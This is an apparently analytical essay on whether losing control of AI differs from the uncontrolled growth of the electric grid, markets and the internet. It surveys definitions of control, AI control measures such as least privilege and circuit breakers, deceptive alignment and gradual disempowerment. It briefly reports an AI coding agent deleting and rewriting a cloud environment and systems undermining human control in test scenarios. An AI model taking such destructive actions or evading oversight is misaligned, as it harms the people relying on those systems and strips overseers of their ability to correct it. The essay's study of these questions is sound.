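# Is Control over AI Different from Society's Control over the Electric Grid, Markets and the Internet?

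## The claim and what control means

Loss of control is one of the main risks that researchers and governments associate with artificial intelligence (AI). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems run outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely that is and how bad it would be. Some writers object instead that there was never any control to lose. They argue that people depend every day on the electric grid, markets and the internet, and that nobody ever controlled any of them. The grid and the internet are infrastructure, meaning shared systems that many other activities depend on. Markets are less tangible, but the comparison includes them because they too coordinate millions of people without a central planner.

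Laid out as an argument, the claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody controlled the internet, markets or the electric grid.
2. AI is another system of the same sort.
3. So losing control of AI would be nothing new.

Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, an essay by Amar Bhidé, comes close to this claim. It groups AI with steam engines, aeroplanes, the internet and vaccines, all of which developed through a "massively multiplayer game that defies top-down command and control". The computer engineer Edward Lee largely accepts the argument in *Are We Losing Control?*, though he thinks people can still nudge technology. Others argue that laws, firms and standards bodies did govern earlier technologies and can govern AI as well. Those who think advanced AI is different in kind reject the comparison because a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at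 nearly all intellectual tasks) would form plans, which a power station does not do. One can also accept that nobody steered the older systems but deny that AI resembles them. On that view, the older systems stayed tolerable because they depended on people as workers, customers and taxpayers, and AI may not.

Apart from these disputes, the argument works only if "control" means the same thing in the premise and the conclusion, and it does not. Bhidé's sentence is about how a technology develops over decades, while the safety report's definition is about running systems that nobody can control. A person could consistently believe that no one planned the internet and that an engineer can disconnect a given server today.

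### Setting goals and getting them

The literature on AI has no agreed definition of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found that they differ in several ways and cover different ranges of outcomes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which includes AI that is merely erratic. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that, by the loosest standards, a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails counts as a loss of control.

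Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most of this work never establishes what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, which a player can win but not reliably. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who warns that AI may come to control its controllers, instead breaks control into five properties. Chin and colleagues' broader definition is useful here because it applies to a town council or a market regulator as readily as to a machine.

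It also makes control relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues write a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is a system for reaching it. The function's value is "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it. Someone is in control of a goal if at least one system available to them gives a "yes" for that goal. So a town can be in control of its drinking water but not its floods.

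Four things have to be in place. Consider a town that wants clean river water.

The council must be able to set a goal and to revise it. Suppose it decides that the river should be safe for swimming by next summer. If the council can't agree on a target, the river may still run clean, but only by luck. If a drought puts safe swimming out of reach and the council keeps spending on it because nobody will revise the target, it may run out of money for something it cares about more, such as safe tap water.

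Next, the town needs a continuous loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, because the river keeps changing. Any step can fail. A laboratory that tests the water once a month can miss a two-day spill. Officials with accurate results may fail to decide, or may continue with last year's plan. Even if they decide correctly, the repair crew may arrive after the pollution has gone downstream.

The town also needs enough capacity to meet whatever disturbs the river. Chin and colleagues take this from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds, roughly, that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances. For example, a sewage works might cope with ordinary rain but overflow in a storm. A system also may not use all the capacity it has. If the manager never runs the pumps at full power because of the electricity bill, the spare capacity doesn't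 help the river. Too many problems at once can also overwhelm a town, as when inspectors who could deal with any one leaking septic tank face a thousand.

Finally, the goals of the parts must agree with the goal of the whole. Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned when acting on one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned when acting on one puts the other at risk. Suppose the manager of the works earns a bonus for the share of water samples that pass, so he takes samples only on good days. His equipment runs well and he gets what he wants, but the town has lost control of its river. Alignment has the same sense in AI, where it means the degree to which a system, whether a machine or an institution, does what people want.

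No one meets all four conditions perfectly, and Chin and colleagues conclude that absolute control does not exist. People miss trains, companies damage goods and governments lose elections, and each of these is a loss of control on their definition. They add that AI far below superintelligence can already cause such losses. This partly supports the claim, because losing some control is nothing new, but it doesn't settle much. The interesting differences are in how much control someone loses, over which goals, and whether they can get it back. *Signals in the Noise* describes a scale from Apollo Research that runs from "deviation", where the harm stays below national level, through a "bounded" loss that is severe and hard but not impossible to contain, to a "strict" loss that is maximally severe and permanent.

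Some social theorists would reject the definition. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who call control a collapsing fantasy and argue that outsiders can disturb a political system or a public debate but can never command it. The reply is that the methods Watson and Brezovec recommend instead, such as watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, are close to what control already means when the system's parts are people. A delivery company, for example, sets routes and pays bonuses without directing its drivers' every movement, and the parcels mostly arrive. If that counts as control, markets and the internet may have been under more of it than the claim allows. Otherwise, nobody controls a school or a delivery company either, and it is unremarkable that nobody controlled the internet.

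### Control of what, and by whom

In everyday talk about controlling a technology, people conflate at least three things. The first is operating it, such as keeping a sewage works, the grid or a particular AI model running today. The second is directing its development, as when a town decides what kinds of sewage works and industry will line its river in thirty years. The third is securing its results, such as clean water in that river. Success at one does not guarantee the others. A town can run its sewage works faultlessly while farm runoff kills the river, and it can have a clean river that it did nothing to plan.

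Directing a technology's development involves a well-known difficulty that Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. Early on, when a technology is still easy to change, nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is often so embedded in the economy and in daily life that changing it is hard. This is a weaker claim than technological determinism, the view that technology follows a path people cannot much alter, because the dilemma concerns when people act, and some times are better than others. As for results, Lee (2024), in *Are We In Control?*, argues that even if every deliberate design decision were ethical, there would be little assurance of a good outcome, because technology and society keep changing each other.

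Writers on AI also switch between these meanings. Chin and colleagues note that authors often treat losing control of AI systems as if it led directly to losing the ability to shape the world, without explaining how. Either loss can happen without the other. People might keep the ability to switch off every machine and still no longer get what they want from the economy, or they might leave a machine unsupervised and get everything they asked for.

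It also matters who has control. Suppose a city upstream of the town discharges untreated sewage into the river. The city has set a goal, cheap disposal, and reliably achieves it, but the town loses its clean water. Whether "people" control the river then has no good answer, because one group controls it for its own purposes and at another's expense.

Claims that "humanity never controlled" something have the same problem. Chin and colleagues write that humanity has no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. A firm or a state has all of these to some extent. It could therefore be true that humanity never controlled the internet and that particular companies and governments controlled large parts of it. Humanity can sometimes exercise control, though. In Chin and colleagues' example, scientists detected that chlorofluorocarbons were thinning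 the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals, the bans took effect, and the layer has been gradually recovering. This is a complete loop of sensing, deciding and intervening at the scale of the planet, but there was one identifiable class of chemicals to ban, and markets and AI have no equivalent. At the other extreme, Chin and colleagues point to what Kulveit and colleagues named gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without any single decision causing it, and each firm or ministry that hands a task to AI may be acting sensibly given its own aims.

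### Three tests

For the grid, markets, the internet and AI, three narrow questions about reversibility, steerability and agency are easier to answer with evidence than the overly blunt question of whether anyone controlled them. A system can do well on one of the three and badly on another.

Reversibility is whether people can halt a system, live without it, or undo it, and what they would lose by doing so. In *Reversible Experiments*, a study of deep underground disposal of nuclear waste, Bergen (2015) says a technology is reversible if people can stop its further development and use, and can undo its bad consequences. He concludes that geological disposal fails both conditions. Decades of investment, regulation and institutional commitment have locked it in, and burial would make the waste harder to neutralise if someone later found a method. Lock-in is also the reason to separate halting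 a system from living without it, since people may have a way to switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so.

Suppose a tannery pollutes the town's river. The council can close it in a day, so halting is easy. Living without it is harder if half the town works there. Chromium will stay in the riverbed for years after the tannery closes, so undoing the damage may be impossible. With AI, even halting is easy only in some cases. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall open weights, which are a trained model's numerical parameters, published for anyone to copy and run.

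Steerability is people's ability to change what a system does, in a direction they choose, while it keeps running. For example, the council might let the tannery stay open but make it treat its waste. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) argues that AI systems are harder to steer than older ones because they contain artificial agents that can act without human intervention, interact with their surroundings and adapt to them. In older systems, only the people could do this. He therefore thinks good initial design is not enough, and that people should monitor how a system evolves and be able to intervene. How far this holds depends on the system, since many deployed models change only when their developers update them.

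Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions, including actions that respond to attempts to interfere. A tannery owner who learns that inspectors sample the river at noon can discharge waste at night, whereas the river itself does not respond to being inspected. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test for agency, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice can go left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gives the mouse a 70 per cent chance of reaching it. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of the change, it will start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt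 if someone widened the pipe.

The test is less clear in borderline cases. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat alone as an agent, but they do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. They say much the same of a trained AI policy that no longer learns. That conclusion does not necessarily apply to a system that reads an error message and tries another route within the same task. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that whether something is an agent depends on choices the observer makes, such as where to draw its boundary and what to count as its goal. This complicates the comparison with markets and corporations, because a corporation looks much more like an agent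 when its managers are included within the boundary.

### AI at the end of 2026

An AI agent, in the industry's sense, is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and making its own intermediate choices. As of December 2026, the best agents often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and companies run them in teams. Agents can also do damage. Chin and colleagues report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rewrote the environment behind a cost-tracking tool in the company's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. They also describe an espionage campaign in which an allegedly state-sponsored group got Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out much of the hacking autonomously. Nobody has built a superintelligence. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the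 abilities that loss of control would require, but not at the level that would make it possible. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) could cite systems that had used limited forms of these abilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios. It treated this as evidence about component skills, not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Newer models have come out since both assessments.

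## The view that nobody was ever in control

Edward Lee puts this view most plainly in *Are We Losing Control?*, where he answers no because "we can't lose what we don't have". He rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that every feature of a technology comes from somebody's deliberate decision. Lee held this belief for most of his forty years of writing software, but he now thinks engineers are closer to agents of mutation in a Darwinian process. In his view, the programming languages, code libraries and message boards engineers use shape a program more than their own decisions do, and the surrounding culture strongly influences whether the program catches on.

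Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats in Brittany. Boatbuilders copy existing boats. A badly made one sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it, and in that sense the sea shapes the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook in the same way, more than its engineers did. Facebook then changes its users, who change Facebook again. He therefore expects little from laws that constrain only companies. He thinks privacy laws have mostly produced annoying pop-up notices, and that people give up their data anyway.

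Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further and argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least to a first approximation. They think people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever they decide. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They benefit if readers think automation is inevitable, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by asking software engineers to join them.

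Their main evidence is that separate inventors often find the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design the same day. If any one of these inventors had given up, aluminium, jets and telephones would probably have arrived at about the same time anyway. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

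Separate civilisations also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Americas in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues take this as a sign that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They add that attempts to hold back useful technologies have often failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for government access, but the policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

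The view that nobody was in control doesn't require a theory of invention. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) argue that large language models resemble much older systems, namely markets and bureaucracies. The title refers to an internet meme that depicts a chatbot as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the argument, Farrell (2023) describes how people once traded mostly with neighbours and owed loyalty to a lord they knew. Markets, state bureaucracies and mass democracy replaced those ties with impersonal systems that handle more information than anyone can grasp. Prices summarize some of this information, as Friedrich Hayek argued, so a carmaker needs to know what a battery costs but not how miners extract lithium. Officials similarly reduce a family's circumstances to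 a category on a form.

People gained enormously from these systems, but they were also at the mercy of something they could not understand, for example when they lost a job to economic change or got stuck in a bureaucratic process. Some technologists fear a "Singularity", in which machine intelligence overtakes humanity. Farrell, following Shalizi, answers that it already happened, at least a century or two ago. On this view, language models are a new and still small addition to these older systems, and neither man regards them as agents. This is probably the most persuasive of the arguments, because most people have dealt with a benefits office or a mortgage rate that nobody seemed to be in charge of.

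### Control that shrinks with time

The idea is much older than language models. In *The Technological Society*, published in English in 1964, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul declared that technique had become autonomous and obeyed its own laws. By technique he meant efficient methods of every kind, including administrative ones. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, examined the theme of technology out of control in political thought. He took the worry seriously, but part of his explanation was that people had not tried to take control. They accepted the disruption from new technology as inevitable because nobody asked about the alternatives. If so, some control was available but unused. Winner also complained that studies of technology kept concluding that mankind must now decide, without explaining how it could.

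The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the spread of electricity between 1880 and 1930, made the idea more precise by arguing that large technical systems acquire momentum. An electricity network begins as a few machines and a handful of people who can still change their minds. As it grows, it gathers manufacturers, government agencies, professional societies and university departments, and many of their staff have skills and careers that depend on the network continuing as it is. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) gives the survival of the QWERTY keyboard as a small example. According to Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Hughes thought it took something as large as a war to divert a mature system, though later work suggests that regulation and social movements, together with technical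 change, can also do it. They add that mature systems can decline, as electric streetcars did in the United States and coal did in Britain.

Hughes (1991) did not think that technology had been out of control from the start. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* compares London and Chicago in the early twentieth century. Chicago had a single electricity system, with several large power stations and low costs. London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. A Londoner's toaster, the lights at the office and the street lamps on the way home might all run on different kinds of electricity. Parliament was to blame, rather than British science or engineering. From 1882 onwards it passed laws that kept electricity supply within the boundaries of parishes, counties and other local governments, which could not regulate or buy a network that spread beyond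 their borders. Engineers complained that these boundaries were mostly medieval and had nothing to do with economics.

The local governments were in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, because they wanted to keep utilities small enough to govern and did so for many years. This made electricity expensive for Londoners. Hughes saw no contradiction between such control and technological momentum. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1980s interview in American Heritage, he rejected the idea that technology is something "out there" that does things to people, but he also said it had "a tremendous momentum" and rarely changed course.

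Collingridge's dilemma of control is also about timing, as his example of the car shows. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the harm was plain, but cars had become hard to change. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work. That work includes his proposed remedy, corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily.

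Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog from cars, nobody could have said how much it was worth spending to watch for it. Croy also thinks Collingridge's dilemma is too stark. With many technologies, people are neither completely ignorant nor completely locked in, and they can predict the effects to some degree. Someone planning for electric cars in 1990, for instance, could forecast the consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could for the cars of that time.

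Hughes and Collingridge both describe control that people have early on and find harder to exercise later, so neither supports the view that nobody was ever in control. If they are right, people have control to lose, and the important question about AI is how entrenched it already is.

### Nudges, refusals and delays

Lee takes back much of his claim in his closing lines, where he says that people can nudge technology and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. A captain who can turn a supertanker, however slowly, has some control over where it goes. Lee has shown only that nobody designs a technology completely, a standard no one meets for anything. His Darwinian picture allows for weaker kinds of control. Dog breeders could not design a dog from scratch, but they got short legs when they wanted them by choosing which dogs had puppies. If a harbour refuses to register leaky boats,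 its rules affect which boats people copy, as the sea does. Lee's own proposals, such as incentives, penalties and public education, work in this way.

Still, a nudge only counts as control if it reliably moves things in the intended direction, and Lee complains that privacy laws failed to do that. Whether people can do better depends on the particular laws and technologies, and the comparison with evolution doesn't settle it.

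Mechanize's argument is harder to answer because it cites many cases. Luke Drago responds with cases of his own in *Technocalvinism*. He also has a company to promote, Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve a single user. Drago accepts that inventions build on earlier ones and that several people often take the next step at the same time, but he denies that this determines what a society will build. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, although they had slaves who could have pushed carts. Greeks in the second century BC built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything so complex again until at least the fourteenth century. The method for making Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years.

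I would not lean heavily on these cases.

Some historians say the Aztecs had no carts because they had no animals to pull them. If so, one of the conditions for the technology was missing after all. Ancient societies were also far more isolated than modern ones. Today a technology that one country neglects can arrive from another, so a refusal works only if almost every country joins it.

Drago's modern examples are better. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on cost, and now it can. The United States went to the moon long before any market would have paid for it. He also notes that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable, and that OpenAI started as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. Such choices probably affected when AI arrived and who built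 it, but they don't show that anyone could have prevented it, since another laboratory might soon have done the same. Drago also hopes AI tools that assist workers can keep competing with AI that replaces them. That looks less likely than it did in 2025, because his argument relied partly on how poor AI agents were then.

Human reproductive cloning is a harder case for Mechanize. It has been feasible for about a generation, yet societies worldwide have refused it. Barnett and colleagues concede that it looks like a genuine counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a real competitive advantage, so societies have given up little so far by refusing it. They argue similarly that the United States could nearly abandon nuclear power because coal, oil and gas could do the same job for about the same price. Both explanations are plausible, but Drago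 is right that they narrow the claim. The new claim is that people can refuse a technology they can easily do without, but not one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. That may well be true of AI, but it is a weaker claim than that nobody was ever in control.

Drago also calls the position unfalsifiable, which is only partly fair. People can estimate in advance whether a technology offers a large and quick advantage, then see whether anyone manages to refuse it. London's electricity looks like a counterexample to Mechanize's view, because cheap power was a large advantage and Chicago already had it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that Britain only delayed the inevitable, but they set no time limit, so they can count any refusal as a delay. Delay is also often worthwhile, because if a country puts off a technology for thirty years, most of the workers it would have displaced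 will have reached retirement, and the government will have had time to learn from other countries' mistakes.

The simultaneous inventions also prove less than they seem to. Hall could not have kept aluminium from the world, because Héroult had the same process. This is evidence that a single inventor matters little, but it has no bearing on whether a government could have regulated the smelters.

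### From "never controlled" to "nothing new"

Suppose nobody did control the grid, markets or the internet. That would support the modest conclusion that the lack of anyone choosing AI's long-run path is not a new kind of problem, because nobody chose the long-run path of those systems either.

Even if nobody ever controlled the older systems, the effects of AI may not be familiar. Nobody in fourteenth-century Europe controlled the common cold or the plague, but the plague killed far more people. The lack of control over older systems is reassuring only if AI will affect people in roughly the same way those systems did. Neither Lee's account of evolution nor Mechanize's account of invention gives any reason to believe this, since a process that nobody directs can produce nuclear weapons as well as fishing boats.

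The inference also confuses directing a technology's development with operating it. Even if Mechanize is right that nobody could have prevented the jet engine, a pilot can still throttle one back. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI workers are coming, but that doesn't settle whether those workers will do what people tell them.

Farrell calls the older systems terrifying as well as indispensable. He also points out a difference that counts against the comparison. In principle, someone can follow the paper trail of a bureaucratic decision and work out why an official made it, whereas in 2023 he considered the workings of a language model effectively incomprehensible. One of his inhuman systems, democracy, also lets people organise against things they dislike, including what markets and bureaucracies do to them. People living among those systems therefore had some recourse, and it takes a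 further argument to show that they would have as much against AI.

People who accept that nobody was ever in control disagree about what to do. Lee worries about an Orwellian state and wants better nudges. Farrell wants researchers to study how language models will change markets, bureaucracies and democracy, and Mechanize wants to speed up automation.

Barnett expects AI to break with precedent. In an article from earlier in 2025, which Drago quotes, he notes that past technologies automated particular tasks, while an AI that could do every job might drive down wages across the economy. He guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize has since argued that most people would still live well, because governments would redistribute the wealth, as they already do on a large scale. But even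 if nobody controlled the old economy, one in which most people could not survive on what they earn would be new to countries that have grown richer through two centuries of automation.

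## The view that institutions controlled past technologies and can control AI

The best-known writers who reject the claim's first premise are Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform society over decades, as those technologies did, which would give people and institutions time to shape the change. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

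Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), notes that powerful technologies from cars to social media have had unpredictable effects on society. So they agree with Lee that no one planned what electricity or the internet did to the world. But they believe that firms, regulators and users have many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects. This can be true even if the effects surprise everyone.

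### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish stages of technological change that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. Individuals and firms then decide whether to use the products, and the technology gradually spreads through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. A breakthrough can speed up the first stage without affecting the pace of the rest. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

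The later stages are especially slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so the tool relied partly on doctors having already suspected it. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of them still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old.

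The other half of their argument concerns power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think intelligence is the wrong thing to worry about. An AI system's power depends largely on things outside it, such as passwords, money, machinery and legal permission.

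Narayanan and Kapoor describe a causal chain from growing capability to growing power to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, hoping that a powerful system will have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to intervene earlier in the chain, by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

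Limiting an AI system's permissions only works if AI is not much more capable than people who have AI to help them. If a system could persuade the people guarding it to do anything, or predict whatever they would do, those limits would not last long. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real tasks, such as chess, at which AI can far outperform people.

### Limits that don't depend on trust

Most of the methods they list come from cybersecurity and from the engineering of other hazardous systems. Suppose a firm has an AI agent pay its suppliers. The firm can first audit the agent by running it on last year's invoices, and repeat the audit every few months. It can monitor payments as they happen and alert a person when one looks odd. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent can access one account with a modest balance but not the payroll. A circuit breaker stops all payments once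 the day's total passes a threshold, much as exchanges halt trading under rules that followed the Flash Crash of 2010. A fail-safe holds payments if the agent malfunctions. The firm can also make payments reversible by delaying them for a day so that someone can cancel them.

None of this requires the agent to be honest or to share the firm's goals, which is a large part of its appeal.

Narayanan and Kapoor have less confidence in requiring a person to approve every action. A clerk who has to approve a thousand payments a day will soon stop reading them, and a competitor that skips the approvals will have lower costs. They also doubt that alignment alone is enough. Whether a persuasive email is used to sell shoes or steal passwords depends on what the sender does after the model writes it. Spam filters and browser warnings protect the recipient in both cases. They credit alignment, though,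 with reducing harmful and biased outputs and deterring casual misuse. They treat deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to be aligned, as an engineering problem where defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the system's internals.

Limits make agents less useful. An agent with access to every account can do more work than one limited to a single account, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to be constantly tempted to let agents handle larger tasks from start to finish. They count on the risk of expensive errors to hold firms back.

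### Whether competition rewards control

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, where they think safety helped to cause success. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits. They may be right, but four companies are a small sample. A regulator, rather than customers, took away Cruise's licence, so the case supports regulation at least as much as it supports market forces.

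Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation as well as markets, because competition often pushes companies to cut corners on safety. This happened in American garment factories, meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation. Steamboat passengers could not inspect the boiler, so an owner who spent money on a good one gained little from it, and a careless rival could charge less. Regulators stopped this by making companies bear the cost of poor safety, through inspections, liability or labels that told customers what they were buying. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI needs the same kind of regulation, sector by sector.

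The history is encouraging, but it involved learning from accidents. Transport standards took more than a century to develop, and in the early decades of the car nobody thought manufacturers were responsible for safety. Learning this way is tolerable if society can recover from each accident. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one company could grow so large that its failure would bring down civilisation, in which case the company's own bankruptcy would be little comfort. They propose preventing such concentration.

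They also admit that social media went badly. Critics blame feeds driven by recommendation algorithms for many social ills, TikTok pushed its competitors to use such feeds more, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think social media differs from cars because a crash is easy to trace to a particular car, while researchers still dispute what social media does to people. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If so, their optimism applies best to failures that people can trace, such as an agent deleting a database, and much less to slow changes in how people think, work or vote.

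Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also leaves out military AI because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. That is reasonable for one essay, but military AI is a large exception to their argument. Armies don't lose customers after an accident, and a regulator in one country can't stop a race with another. In their own comparison with nuclear technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there was no race to build unsafe nuclear power stations, because accidents do their damage at home, but there was an arms race in nuclear weapons.

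### Fast progress, slower use

The clearest test of their account is how quickly people adopt AI. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, while personal computers reached 20 per cent in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. In the 2025 guide they add that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. About 12 per cent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

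These figures fit their view, but they are old by AI's standards and predate agents that can do a day's programming. More recently, Lee Vinsel told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI in an entirely ordinary, even boring, way (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). Capabilities, meanwhile, have grown faster than most people expected. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026) and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated it more. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly.

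This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who allow for very fast progress in methods. In November 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with the company's model Claude. On their account, even a result like this is little help in predicting when a hospital will let AI choose treatments. They also think reliability lags behind ability. A paper they coauthored with others proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to a note from the Berkman Klein Center (2026). An agent that usually succeeds but fails unpredictably may still be useless for running a payroll.

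Programming fits this view less well. Code is easy to test, and a programmer can try a new tool without waiting for a regulator or redesigning a factory. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told AI researchers that their own field and software engineering were the first to face the question of how to adapt. The barriers that slow AI down in hospitals therefore don't protect every sector, and they are weak in AI research itself, where faster progress would feed back into more capable AI.

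### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that are relevant to whether AI can outmanoeuvre people. The first was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and use simple software. They think such events are partly random and that good forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

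This assumption looked safe in 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots competes against ten professional forecasters, and a negative score means the bots did worse. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots scored -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, -1.25 in spring 2026 and -0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

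A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench as a test that asks about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Many earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters used questions with known answers, which *AI forecasting in 2026* explains can leak into the research. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced its results in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models were compared with people who were no longer forecasting in the test. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

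The prediction has narrowly held so far, because the bots have matched trained people but not meaningfully outperformed them. Whether it continues to hold depends on whether the bots are approaching a ceiling on accuracy or will keep improving past the human level. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, could be shown to beat the market prices they received with the questions. This result is consistent with a ceiling close to the accuracy of markets. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. If that gain came from skill, forecasts can be more accurate than market prices.

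The blogger Scott Alexander had earlier objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant trained people with tools, whose performance can keep improving, possibly with the help of AI. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because people who consult AI forecasters are a poor baseline for judging those forecasters.

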